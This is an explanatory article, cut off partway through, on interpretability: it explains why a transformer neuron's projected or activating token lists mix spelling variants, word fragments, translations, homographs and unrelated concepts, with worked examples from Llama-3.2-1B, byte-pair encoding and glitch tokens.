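# Mixed token lists: why a neuron's top tokens combine spellings, languages, word fragments and unrelated meanings, and how researchers label the neuron

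## What is a neuron's token list, and what turns up in one?

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of similar layers, each containing thousands of small units called neurons. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside these networks, often describe a neuron by a short list of words, either those it makes more likely or those on which it becomes active. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found a neuron in the older model GPT-2 whose list runs "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". Most people would label that neuron "food and drink".

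Many lists are harder to interpret. They may contain one word in four spellings, word endings, a character from another script, or items with no visible connection. Some of these mixtures result from how the model splits text into tokens, so they aren't evidence against a single meaning. Others suggest that the neuron represents several concepts. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the list is produced.

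### From text to a score for every token

A model processes text as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of whole words, pieces of words, single characters and symbols. A token normally includes the space before a word, so " coming" and "coming" are different tokens, and "Coming" is a third. Llama-3.2-1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists eight officially supported languages and says the training text included more, so the vocabulary has to cover several scripts.

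The embedding matrix holds one vector (a row of 2,048 numbers in this model) for each token. A token's row is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the text. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, U, turns the vector into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

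Some models, including Llama-3.2-1B, use the same numbers for both matrices. The embedding then has to both give the layers useful input and distinguish candidate next tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that the output role shapes the embedding more than the input role does.

Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of each layer's two parts, attention and the MLP (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each position separately and contains the neurons discussed here. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, 131,072 in all.

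A neuron has weights on two sides. Its input weights decide when it fires and how strongly, and its output vector is what it adds to the residual stream when it does. In GPT-2 there is one input vector per neuron, and Geva and colleagues write the whole MLP as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here x is the residual stream vector, k is the input vector, v is the output vector, and f is a function that maps negative numbers to nearly zero. The dot product x · k multiplies x and k entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the two vectors point the same way.

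Llama and most other recent models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation as

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)$$

Swish is another flattening curve. The neuron then adds its output vector multiplied by a. Because the second factor can be strongly negative, a gated neuron can subtract its output vector as easily as add it, whereas a GPT-2 neuron can, for most practical purposes, only add it.

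### The projected token list

To see which tokens a neuron favours, multiply its weight vector w by the unembedding matrix:

$$z = wU$$

The result has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) interpret the highest entries as the tokens the neuron most strongly promotes and the lowest as those it suppresses. Sorting the entries produces the projected token list, which depends only on the weights and not on any input text. The same product works for an input vector, where a high entry marks a token direction the neuron responds to rather than one it writes, but "the neuron's top tokens" usually refers to the output vector.

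A toy model with three dimensions and six tokens is small enough to work through by hand. One neuron in it has the output vector w = (2, 1, −1).

| Token | Its column in U | Calculation | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| " coming" | (3, 1, 0) | 6 + 1 − 0 | 7 |
| "Coming" | (2, 1, 0) | 4 + 1 − 0 | 5 |
| " arriving" | (2, 0, 1) | 4 + 0 − 1 | 3 |
| " nut" | (0, 1, 1) | 0 + 1 − 1 | 0 |
| " seven" | (0, −1, 0) | 0 − 1 − 0 | −1 |
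| " leaving" | (−3, 1, 1) | −6 + 1 − 1 | −6 |

The top three tokens are " coming", "Coming" and " arriving", and " leaving" is at the bottom. Geva and colleagues distinguish a token's static score, z, which is the same for every text, from a dynamic coefficient, which is the neuron's activation on a particular text. The neuron adds only the product of the two to the token's logit, and this product enters the token's probability as an exponential factor. If the activation is 0.1, the logit of " coming" rises by 0.7, which multiplies its weight in the softmax by about 2.0, and the logit of " leaving" falls by 0.6, which multiplies its weight by about 0.55. If the activation is −0.1, the weight of " leaving" is multiplied by 1.8 and the weight of " coming" is halved.

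In real models, later layers can cancel what a neuron wrote, and the final vector is normalised before it is multiplied by U. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, account for the normalisation by centring each output vector and scaling it by the weights of that last normalisation before projecting. This changes the list but preserves much of it. When Geva and colleagues computed GPT-2's lists with and without normalisation, the two versions of a neuron's top 30 overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with roughly zero for random vectors. Which tokens appear in a list, especially towards its lower end, therefore depends partly on such choices.

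### Some lists from Llama-3.2-1B

The product, without centring or scaling, gives the following for six neurons in layer 13 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. Layer and neuron numbers start at zero, so layer 13 is the fourteenth of sixteen.

| Neuron | Five highest-ranked tokens, with scores |
|---|---|
| 6 | coming 0.312, Coming 0.268, Coming 0.246, coming 0.228, Up 0.224 |
| 14 | det 0.225, det 0.214, Det 0.205, Det 0.194, DET 0.175 |
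| 8 | es 0.161, ths 0.136, ums 0.130, ues 0.130, oks 0.129 |
| 16 | wa 0.107, /sub 0.087, sub 0.084, wa 0.079, sub 0.077 |
| 13 | disconnected 0.083, connection 0.083, connect 0.083, 负 0.082, disconnect 0.081 |
| 0 | hazi 0.080, unders 0.073, Lak 0.070, OK 0.069, igrants 0.068 |

Neuron 6's token list is about as clean as such lists get. The entries that look like duplicates are different tokens, almost certainly with and without a leading space that the printout hides. "Up" also fits, given "coming up" and "upcoming". Neuron 0's five tokens, by contrast, have nothing obvious in common, and its top score is about a quarter of neuron 6's.

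Among the first twenty neurons of the layer, five have a top score above 0.15, and all five lists are coherent. The other fifteen have top scores between 0.057 and 0.107, and most of their lists look like neuron 0's. Still, the score alone doesn't separate meaningful lists from noise. Neuron 13's top token scores 0.083, hardly more than neuron 0's, yet four of the five tokens on its list are forms of "connect". Scores from different neurons also aren't strictly comparable, because a longer output vector raises every score on its list. To test whether 0.08 is more than a random vector would get, annotators make lists from random vectors.

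### Why both ends of the list matter

The code behind these lists ranks tokens by absolute value. In the toy model it would put " coming" first with 7, " leaving" second with 6 and "Coming" third with 5, and without the minus sign, readers couldn't tell that " leaving" belongs at the other end. Neuron 13's printed list is ambiguous in the same way. The neuron may raise both "connect" and "disconnect", in which case it has to do with connections in general. Or it may raise one and lower the other, in which case "connections" would be a poor label because the neuron separates opposites. Oh and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping two lists for each neuron, the sixteen highest-scoring tokens and the sixteen lowest.

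The top end of a neuron's token list often isn't enough to show what the neuron does, because neurons can lower tokens' scores as well as raise them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a suppression neuron whose clearest effect is to lower the scores of tokens containing an open parenthesis, so the top end of its list would be uninformative. The paper also describes a partition neuron that raises the scores of tokens beginning with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't, so neither end of its list makes full sense without the other.

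There is a further reason in gated models, where a negative activation subtracts the output vector and so promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B that predicts "when" by activating negatively if time-related tokens are among the model's candidates but "when" is not yet. They also point out that flipping the signs of both the linear input vector and the output vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, so which end of its list counts as the top is arbitrary. This partly justifies ranking tokens by absolute value, though keeping the signs would still show which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses together.

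### The list of activating examples

Researchers make the other kind of list by running a large amount of text through the model, recording how strongly the neuron fires at each position, and keeping the passages where it fires most.

*Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* applies the procedure to all 458,752 of Llama-3-8B's neurons. The project fed the model 4 million random segments of educational web text, each 128 tokens long. For each neuron, it kept the 32 segments whose 96th token produced the highest activation, and it displays that token with some context on either side. The run took about twelve hours on one graphics processor. In the lower layers, the project found neurons that respond to one word or part of a word. In higher layers, it found one neuron that responds to the idea of removing something to relieve a bad situation, another that responds to descriptions of intelligent and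 successful people, and another that responds to broken words.

This ranking depends on the texts used. A corpus of educational English will seldom activate a neuron for Thai slang, so that neuron's top 32 examples will be whatever came closest. The sign of the activation matters here too. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) collects separate examples for each of the four possible sign combinations of a gated neuron's two input products. For an OLMo neuron connected with "again", the examples for three of the combinations had no obvious relation to the word. The fourth combination was rare and its activations were small, but its examples included the passages where "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once". A tool that kept only the largest activations would have missed them.

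Even when both lists are sound they need not contain the same words. Another of the OLMo neurons promotes "well", and its strongest activation in the sample fell on "Oh", in a sentence that went on "Oh, well". The activating example shows the word before, the projected list the word after. (Sometimes the two sides disagree in earnest, which matters when it comes to testing a label.)

### Five kinds of mixture

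What turns up in these lists falls into five kinds, and a single list can contain several of them.

Spelling variants turn up most often, such as "coming" and "Coming", or "det" in five forms. Some variants differ in capitalization or a leading space, and others are misspellings. Geva and colleagues print a GPT-2 list that consists almost entirely of "thank" and "thanks", repeated several times. They attribute the repeats to special characters that the printout leaves out.

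Fragments are pieces of words that have their own entries in the vocabulary. Some are easy to trace to a word. One neuron in the same GPT-2 study promotes "transparency, disclosure, clearer, parency, iquette, humility", where "parency" comes from "transparency" and "iquette" from "etiquette". The five tokens listed for neuron 8 in the Llama table are all fragments with a grammatical link, as each is the ending of a word in -s, usually a plural ("months", "albums", "books"). Other fragments, such as "hazi", are hard to trace to a particular word.

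Translations are words for the same concept in different languages, such as "dog", "perro" and "Hund". The twenty Llama lists contain no clear example. Neuron 13's list includes the Chinese character 负, but it means "negative" or "to bear", depending on context, not "connect". Someone who reads the language has to check whether a token in a foreign script is a translation.

Homographs are different words with the same spelling. A GPT-2 list that begins "free, fit, legal" also includes "sound". Among those words it is presumably the adjective, as in "safe and sound", rather than the noun for a noise, but the token is the same for both. This can also happen across languages. The token "det" begins English words such as "detain" and is also the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish word for "it". Neuron 14's list looks uniform, but it doesn't show which of these uses the neuron is about.

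The last kind of mixture combines unrelated concepts. Neuron 16's list contains forms of "wa" and forms of "sub", which have no evident connection. Because the tokens are ranked by absolute value, the two groups might have opposite signs. Geva and colleagues show a longer example from a model trained on Wikipedia, where most of a neuron's top 30 tokens concern position ("front", "ahead", "rear", "upstream") and three concern naming ("Name", "surname", "name").

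The first four kinds can all occur in a neuron with one meaning. Separate groups of unrelated words are evidence against a single meaning. A list with no groups at all, like neuron 0's, does not show that the neuron has five concepts. Oh and colleagues examined every neuron in a 405-million-parameter model that they had trained from three different random starts. Most of the neurons acted through later layers, which used their output, and few had a visible effect on the logits. The vocabulary projection describes those few, most of them in the last layers. For the rest, the tokens nearest to the output vector may be irrelevant. If so, an incoherent list reflects the limits of the projection and provides very little evidence about how many concepts the neuron has.

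### Polysemy, polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemy and polysemanticity are often confused. A word is polysemous if it has several related meanings, as "head" does when it refers to a part of the body or the person in charge of a department. ("Bank", the usual example, is strictly a pair of homographs, because the bank that lends money and the bank of a river are separate words.) A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to or promotes several unrelated concepts. Either can occur without the other. A neuron for physical health might list "sound" and "fit", which are both ambiguous, and still represent only one concept, while a neuron that fires on both Python code and romance novels is polysemantic even if every token on its list has one meaning.

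Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition than most, calling a neuron polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour for both. A token list alone can't show that a neuron meets this definition, because a projected list involves no activations and a list of activating examples involves no interventions.

Superposition is the claim that a network as a whole stores more concepts than it has dimensions or neurons, as overlapping directions. It is the most popular explanation of polysemantic neurons, because if there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons have to help represent several. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in tiny networks. As concepts became sparser, meaning that each was present in fewer inputs, neurons went from representing one concept to representing several.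 A single model could contain both kinds of neuron.

However, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that polysemantic units can appear without any superposition. For example, in a layer with two units, one concept could have the direction (1, 1) and another the direction (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere, but each unit takes part in both. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues define superposition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) by the overlap of concept directions, not by what single neurons do.

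It is less clear how much an arbitrary rotation of concepts relative to neurons matters in the MLP. Such a rotation is expected in the residual stream, where no operation singles out individual coordinates and nothing pushes the model to align concepts with them. In the MLP, a nonlinear function applies to each neuron separately, which makes an arbitrary rotation less likely. However, Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic for another reason, even though the network had at least as many neurons as concepts.

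## Why do spelling variants, misspellings and word fragments appear together?

Spelling variants and fragments both come from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build it before training the model, using counts of character sequences and no information about meaning. The model then has to learn from its training text that " coming" and "Coming" are one word, and that " b" followed by "ury" is "bury". How well it learns this affects which tokens appear together in a neuron's list.

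### Byte-pair encoding on four words

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, a data compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to splitting words. The algorithm starts with single characters as its tokens, counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, and joins the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and joining until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

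The code in that paper runs on a tiny text containing "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The original method adds an end-of-word symbol to each word. Without that symbol, as in lecture slides from Stanford (2024), the vocabulary starts with ten letters and grows like this:

| Step | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
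| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest |

Where two pairs tie, as "e + s" and "s + t" do in step 1, the code takes the one it found first.

The tokenizer splits any other text by applying the same merges in the same order. After seven merges, "newest" is a single token, while "widest", which is half as common, is split into "w", "i", "d", "est". The word "lowest" never occurred in the sample and becomes "low" and "est", which happen to be its stem and suffix. The misspelling "newset" becomes "new", "s", "e", "t", because swapping two letters removed the pairs that the later merges combine. A misspelling gets its own token only if it was common in the sample.

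Language models' tokenizers often split words without regard to grammar. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer cuts "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The same tokenizer cuts " Hawaii" into two tokens and " hawaii" into four. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", split into " O", "str", "ich" and "es", and reports that models generally did better on inputs in which no word was split.

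Variants arise because the algorithm only compares characters, so it treats "C" and "c" as being as different as "C" and "x". A leading space also makes a different token, so three kinds of capitalisation, each with or without the space, give a word six possible forms. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, counted these forms in cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 whole. These have 4.2 forms each on average, and 771 of them have all six. Neuron 14's list contains five of the six possible forms of "det".

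*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports that Llama 3's vocabulary adds about 28,000 tokens to cl100k's. It also notes that cl100k's rules let a token begin with a single punctuation mark, which explains the "/sub" in neuron 16's list.

Not every form of a word is a single token. In cl100k, " together" is one token, but without the leading space it splits into "to" and "gether". Land and Meister found 5,178 words like this. If a neuron promotes " together", its top-token list can't include the form without the space, because each entry is a single token.

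The number of variants in a list therefore depends partly on the tokenizer. Land and Meister tested an alternative tokenizer, inspired by work on reverse-engineering the one used by Anthropic's Claude models. It puts a marker at each word boundary and uses separate codes for capitals, so that "coming", " coming" and "Coming" can share one vocabulary entry. Small models trained with it predicted English and Russian text slightly better than models with the usual tokenizer, but there was no significant difference for Korean. With such a vocabulary, neuron 6's list could contain one form of "coming" instead of four, even if the neuron did exactly the same thing.

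### Why one neuron promotes all the forms

The tokenizer gives the model no indication that " coming" and "Coming" are related. Their vectors start out random and become similar during training. In the simplest form of training, each column of the unembedding matrix changes after each prediction by

$$\Delta u_t = \eta\,(y_t - p_t)\,h$$

Here u is the column for token t, h is the final residual stream vector, p is the probability the model gave to t, and η is a small step size. y is 1 if t came next and 0 otherwise. Each update moves the column towards h if t came next and slightly away from h if it didn't. Over many predictions, the column becomes a weighted sum of the vectors for the contexts in which the token did or did not appear, so two tokens that follow the same contexts have similar sums.

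Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, tested this by giving every token in a 16,000-token vocabulary an identical twin and choosing between the two at random each time the token occurred in the training text. Nothing in the input marked which tokens were twins, yet the small model they trained learned input embeddings for them with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The twins of frequent tokens had more similar embeddings than those of rare tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on language tasks using only one twin from each pair, and its accuracy was 0.71 whether it was tested on those twins or the others. The model needed roughly 17% more training text to reach the same performance as one trained without duplicates.

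Real variants that differ in a space, a capital or a plural -s were less alike, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.4. Merging them hurt the model about as much as removing 5–10% of its training text. Variants aren't perfectly interchangeable, since "Now" tends to begin a sentence and "now" doesn't. A space can also matter more than it appears to, since the token " he" is the pronoun, while "he" without a space may be the end of "breathe".

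Even a cosine of 0.4 is high for vectors of this size. With 2,048 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, and the closest of 128,256 random vectors to a given one would reach only about 0.1. Token vectors aren't random, because they also reflect grammar and word frequency. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that they matched human judgements of word similarity, parts of speech and frequency most closely about 15% of the way through training. Still, a neuron whose output vector points in the same direction as the vector for " coming" will usually raise "Coming" well above unrelated tokens.

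Neuron 6 probably does more than copy one token's vector. If it only copied the vector for " coming", and the other forms had a cosine of 0.4 with " coming" and columns of equal length, they would score about 0.12, compared with the top score of 0.31. They actually score between 0.23 and 0.27. Either the forms of "coming" are more alike in Llama-3.2-1B than the average pair in Schäfer and colleagues' much smaller model, or the neuron's output vector points in a direction the forms share.

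Variants of a word don't always appear together. The partition neuron in GPT-2 raises tokens with a leading space and lowers those without, so it pushes the two forms of every word in opposite directions. Rare forms can also be missing from a list because their vectors had too few updates to align with those of the other forms, so the absence of "COMING" is weak evidence about what a neuron does.

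### What five variants are worth as evidence

When a neuron's top five tokens are all variants of one word, that is good evidence that the list isn't noise. For a random output vector, the highest-scoring of 128,256 tokens would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. A variant with a cosine of 0.4 to the top token would have an expected score of 0.4 × 4.4, or about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and about 5,000 tokens would score higher. Even a variant with a cosine of 0.8 would typically rank around thirtieth.

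They are much weaker evidence that the neuron represents something broader than the word. Suppose each token's vector has two parts, one for the general idea of arrival and one for the particular word. Every form of "coming" has 0.6 of arrival and 0.8 of "coming". The tokens for "arriving" and "approaching" also have 0.6 of arrival, and 0.8 of their own word. Three neurons then give these scores:

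| What the neuron writes | Each form of "coming" | "arriving" | "approaching" | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "coming" (1.0) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | five forms of "coming" |
| Arrival (1.0) and a little "coming" (0.1) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 | five forms of "coming" |
| Only arrival (1.0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | a mixture of words |

The first two neurons have the same top five tokens, although the first gives every word except "coming" a score of zero and the second responds almost entirely to words about arrival. A list of five different words for arriving would rule out the first neuron. The five variants of "coming" can't distinguish between the two neurons, because together they are close to a single observation.

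Researchers should therefore merge the variants before judging a list, and print more of the list. Merging reduces neuron 6's top five tokens to two items, "coming" and "Up", and neuron 14's to one. On this evidence, "the word *coming*" is a safe label for neuron 6. The broader label "arrival" would need related words further down the list to support it.

### Two readings of a fragment

A fragment may belong to one particular word. Feucht and colleagues describe how a late-layer neuron might fire on " st" and promote "rag", so that the model writes "straggler". In the neuron's list, "rag" would look like the word for a piece of cloth. The fragments "parency" and "iquette", which appeared alongside "transparency" and "humility", are easier to match to a word because few words contain them.

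Alternatively, the fragment may be a string pattern, in which the letters themselves matter. Avrahamy and colleagues split the weights of a neuron in Google's Gemma-2-2B into parts. One part had the top tokens "gl", "Gl" and "GL", and they described it simply as a "gl-" fragment. Other parts of the same neuron had lists such as "ride, riding, rides, bike, horseback" and "donkey, donkeys, horse, horses, mule". Those lists combine variants with other words on the same theme, which the "gl" list lacks.

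Neuron 9 in the Llama layer is harder to place. Its top five tokens are "St", "St", "st", "-st" and "-St", with scores from 0.206 down to 0.157. They could stand for "Saint", for "Street", for the ending of "1st", or for the start of any word in st-. The list alone can't settle this, and merging the variants doesn't help, since what remains is one ambiguous item. Activating examples are more useful here. If the neuron fires only where the text is about to name a church or a saint, the first reading is likely. If it fires before "stone", "step" and "stubborn" alike, the neuron is probably about the letters. (A fragment shared by unrelated words is a case of ambiguity in its own right.)

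Some evidence suggests that models keep a word's meaning and its literal form partly separate. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) separates a word's internal vector into a concept subspace and a token subspace, then does arithmetic in each, such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give Beijing. Arithmetic on capital cities worked best in the concept subspace. Turning a singular noun into a plural worked in both, but changing the -s on a verb worked only in the token subspace. Neuron 8, whose list consists of endings in -s, could therefore respond to plural meaning or to the final letter. "Plural" is the natural label, but the list supports "words ending in -s" equally well.

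### How models reassemble words

A neuron can respond to "northeastern" as a word because the model's early layers combine the word's fragments. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied this mainly in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers.

The researchers first checked whether the model distinguishes words from non-words. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made non-words by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier then used the residual stream at the last token to tell words from non-words. In the first layers it did little better than chance, but by layer 13 it was right 89% of the time. At the second-to-last token, where the word was not yet complete, accuracy reached only 61%. This lower accuracy makes it unlikely that the classifier was only detecting tokens that often occur together.

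In the next experiment, they took words that have their own token and split them into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". In each layer, they looked for the token whose embedding was closest to the residual stream at the last piece. This was the original whole word in more than 80% of cases at layer 15, and in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. When the researchers instead swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, the closest token was the correctly spelled word in only about 40% of cases at the best layer, and in at least one layer for 66% of the words.

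Kaplan and colleagues took words that have no token of their own and inserted the vector from each word's last piece into a new prompt to have the model repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the whole word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer.

The model relied on its MLP layers to recover split words. The researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of the layers. Recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%, whereas removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. When asked for the capital of a country whose name they had split, the model was right 88% of the time with no outputs removed, 74% with random outputs removed, and 41% with the outputs that matched the country's name removed.

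Feucht and colleagues found another sign of the same process. They trained linear classifiers to identify, from the residual stream at one position, the token there and the ones just before it. The classifiers stayed fairly accurate for most tokens, but at the last token of a multi-token word, accuracy dropped sharply within the first layers, over a sample of 80,606 cases in Llama-2-7b. The model seems to replace information about the individual tokens with information about the word. The researchers also tried to use this effect to list all the words a model treats as units, but their method found under 2% of the multi-token words in the text. In Llama-3-8b, only about 5% of the sequences it returned were multi-token words or names.

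Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, narrow down where the model assembles split words. They compared each split word with its single-token version near the end of the network and found that some splits work much better than others. In Llama2-7B, the vector for "fo" and "lder" has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with that of "folder", while "fo" and "od" reach only 0.51 with "food". After "advance" and "d", the model's predicted continuations include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were starting "draft" or "diet".

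Busigin and Pinter then copied the outputs of single components from a successful run into a failed one. When the two words differed in their first piece, replacing the output of attention in the second layer closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. When the words shared the first piece and differed in the second, replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but replacing the output of the second layer's MLP closed 53%. So attention brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models tested, though in some it was spread over more layers.

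The two studies disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving words from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter found that the result improved smoothly as they raised the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, and they take this to rule out the lookup of separate entries. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because Kaplan and colleagues already called their lexicon "soft" and described it as combining several vectors. Busigin and Pinter studied only words that have a single token, so it is still unknown whether words that the tokenizer always splits go through the same process. Most fragments in the lists come from those split words.

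When a word is split into several tokens, the whole word becomes available to the model at the last one. In Llama-2-7b, a neuron that responds to "northeastern" is therefore likely to fire on "astern", and someone who looked only at the marked tokens in its activating examples might label it "ships". Projected token lists, by contrast, can contain the beginnings of words that the model has yet to finish.

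A neuron that fires on both "coming" and the misspelling "comming" may likewise be receiving the corrected word from earlier layers, in which case it needs no separate label for errors. But some neurons do seem to be involved with errors themselves. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, identified neurons that become especially active when the input contains typos. Those in the middle layers did most of the correction that relies on wider context. These neurons also contributed to understanding ordinary text, so "typos" would be an incomplete label even for them. To tell the two cases apart, an annotator can check whether the misspelled words in the examples have anything in common when spelled correctly.

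### Tokens that the model hardly ever saw

Some entries in a list have no meaning to recover. After the seven merges above, the vocabulary still contains "es", "lo" and "ne", but the tokenizer no longer produces them in the sample because every occurrence is now part of a larger token. Sennrich and colleagues mention a real example, "safeguar", which stayed in their vocabulary after every instance had become part of "safeguard".

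Land and Bartolo studied such under-trained tokens, often called glitch tokens because they can make a model produce garbled or unrelated text. The best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp". Besides leftovers from merges, a common cause is training the tokenizer and the model on different text. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on other data, had 200 confirmed glitch tokens, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2 and 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data. A single document can create them. In StarCoder2, a code model, several long tokens come from one file that repeats a run-together piece of "Lorem ipsum" to illustrate long variable names in Java. Typically 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary is affected. Llama3-8B had 556 confirmed cases, including "krvldkf".

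Glitch tokens can enter a neuron's list in two ways. First, a token with an unusually long vector can score highly even if it barely aligns with the neuron's output vector, because the score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine between them. A glitch token whose vector is five times the usual length scores as high with a cosine of 0.05 as an ordinary token does with a cosine of 0.25. Second, under the update rule given earlier, a token that is never the right answer has y = 0 every time, so its column only ever moves away from h. All such tokens receive nearly the same pushes and end up pointing in a similar direction. A neuron whose output vector points roughly that way raises all of them at once, and its list can then look like a cluster of obscure terms.

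Land and Bartolo use that common direction to find them. They average the columns of some tokens known to be unused and measure each token's cosine distance from the average:

$$C_t = 1 - \frac{u_t \cdot u_{ref}}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert u_{ref}\rVert}$$

In models that share one matrix between input and output, such as Llama-3.2-1B, a value near zero marks a token as suspect. In models with separate matrices, a short input embedding is usually enough to mark a token as suspect, because training steadily shrinks the embeddings of tokens that never occur. The researchers then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting the model to repeat each one. If a token's probability stays below 1% on every prompt, it counts as confirmed. For OLMo, the researchers were able to run this second test on all 49,575 tokens. It confirmed 191, of which 175 were among the 2% selected by the first test.

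These tests identify glitch tokens more reliably than odd appearance does. For example, "igrants" in neuron 0's list looks odd, but it is plainly the end of "immigrants", and the tokenizer may well produce it often. Avrahamy and colleagues' method searches for directions that score a few tokens very highly, and it kept settling on glitch tokens, so they now exclude the known ones before the search begins. Similarly, known glitch tokens can be removed from an ordinary projected token list before ranking, so that they don't displace meaningful tokens from the top ten.

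## Why do words from different languages appear in one list?

The tokenizer explains why "coming" appears next to "Coming", but not why "dog" appears next to "perro" and "Hund", which aren't spelled alike. Training makes two tokens' vectors similar when the tokens follow the same contexts, but "perro" mostly follows Spanish text and "dog" mostly follows English text. Their vectors can become similar only if the model's layers turn Spanish and English contexts into similar vectors before the last step.

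Multilingual models seem to represent many concepts in roughly the same form whatever the language, and to represent the language separately. A neuron that writes such a concept raises the scores of the words for it in several languages at once, so a list of translations can come from a neuron with a single meaning.

### A concept plus a language

The simplest version of this idea is a sum, which Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write as

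$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

The first term on the right is a vector for the concept C, and the second is a vector for the language ℓ. The two lie in directions at right angles, so one can change while the other stays the same. Suppose that each token's column in the unembedding matrix also has this form, with 0.8 of its concept and 0.6 of its language. Three neurons would then give these scores:

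| What the neuron writes | "dog" | "perro" | "Hund" | "casa" (Spanish for "house") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept of a dog (1.0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Spanish (1.0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The concept of a dog (1.0) and a little English (0.2) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The neuron in the top row produces a list of translations, and the one below it produces Spanish words with nothing else in common. The neuron in the bottom row still represents dogs, but English words rank first in its list. In a real vocabulary, English tokens such as " dog", "Dog", "dogs" and "puppy" could fill its top five before "perro" appeared. This may partly explain why the twenty Llama lists contain no clear translations.

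Tokenization hides other foreign words, because many have no token of their own. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) selected words for tests of Llama-2. Single tokens made up 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Words without their own token can appear in a list only as fragments. For example, the French for "cloud" is "nuage", which begins with the token "nu". A "nu" on a list about clouds and rain is therefore probably a translation, though it can be mistaken for noise or for the French word for "naked".

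### Concept neurons that several languages share

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for single neurons that respond to the same concept in different languages. They studied copies of BLOOM-560M, an open multilingual model with 24 layers, saved at different points in its training. For each of 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they collected 100 to 1,000 English sentences containing the sense and 1,000 without it, then machine-translated all the sentences into the study's other languages. In each language, they scored every MLP neuron by how well its activation separated the sentences with the concept from those without it, and kept the 500 highest-scoring neurons.

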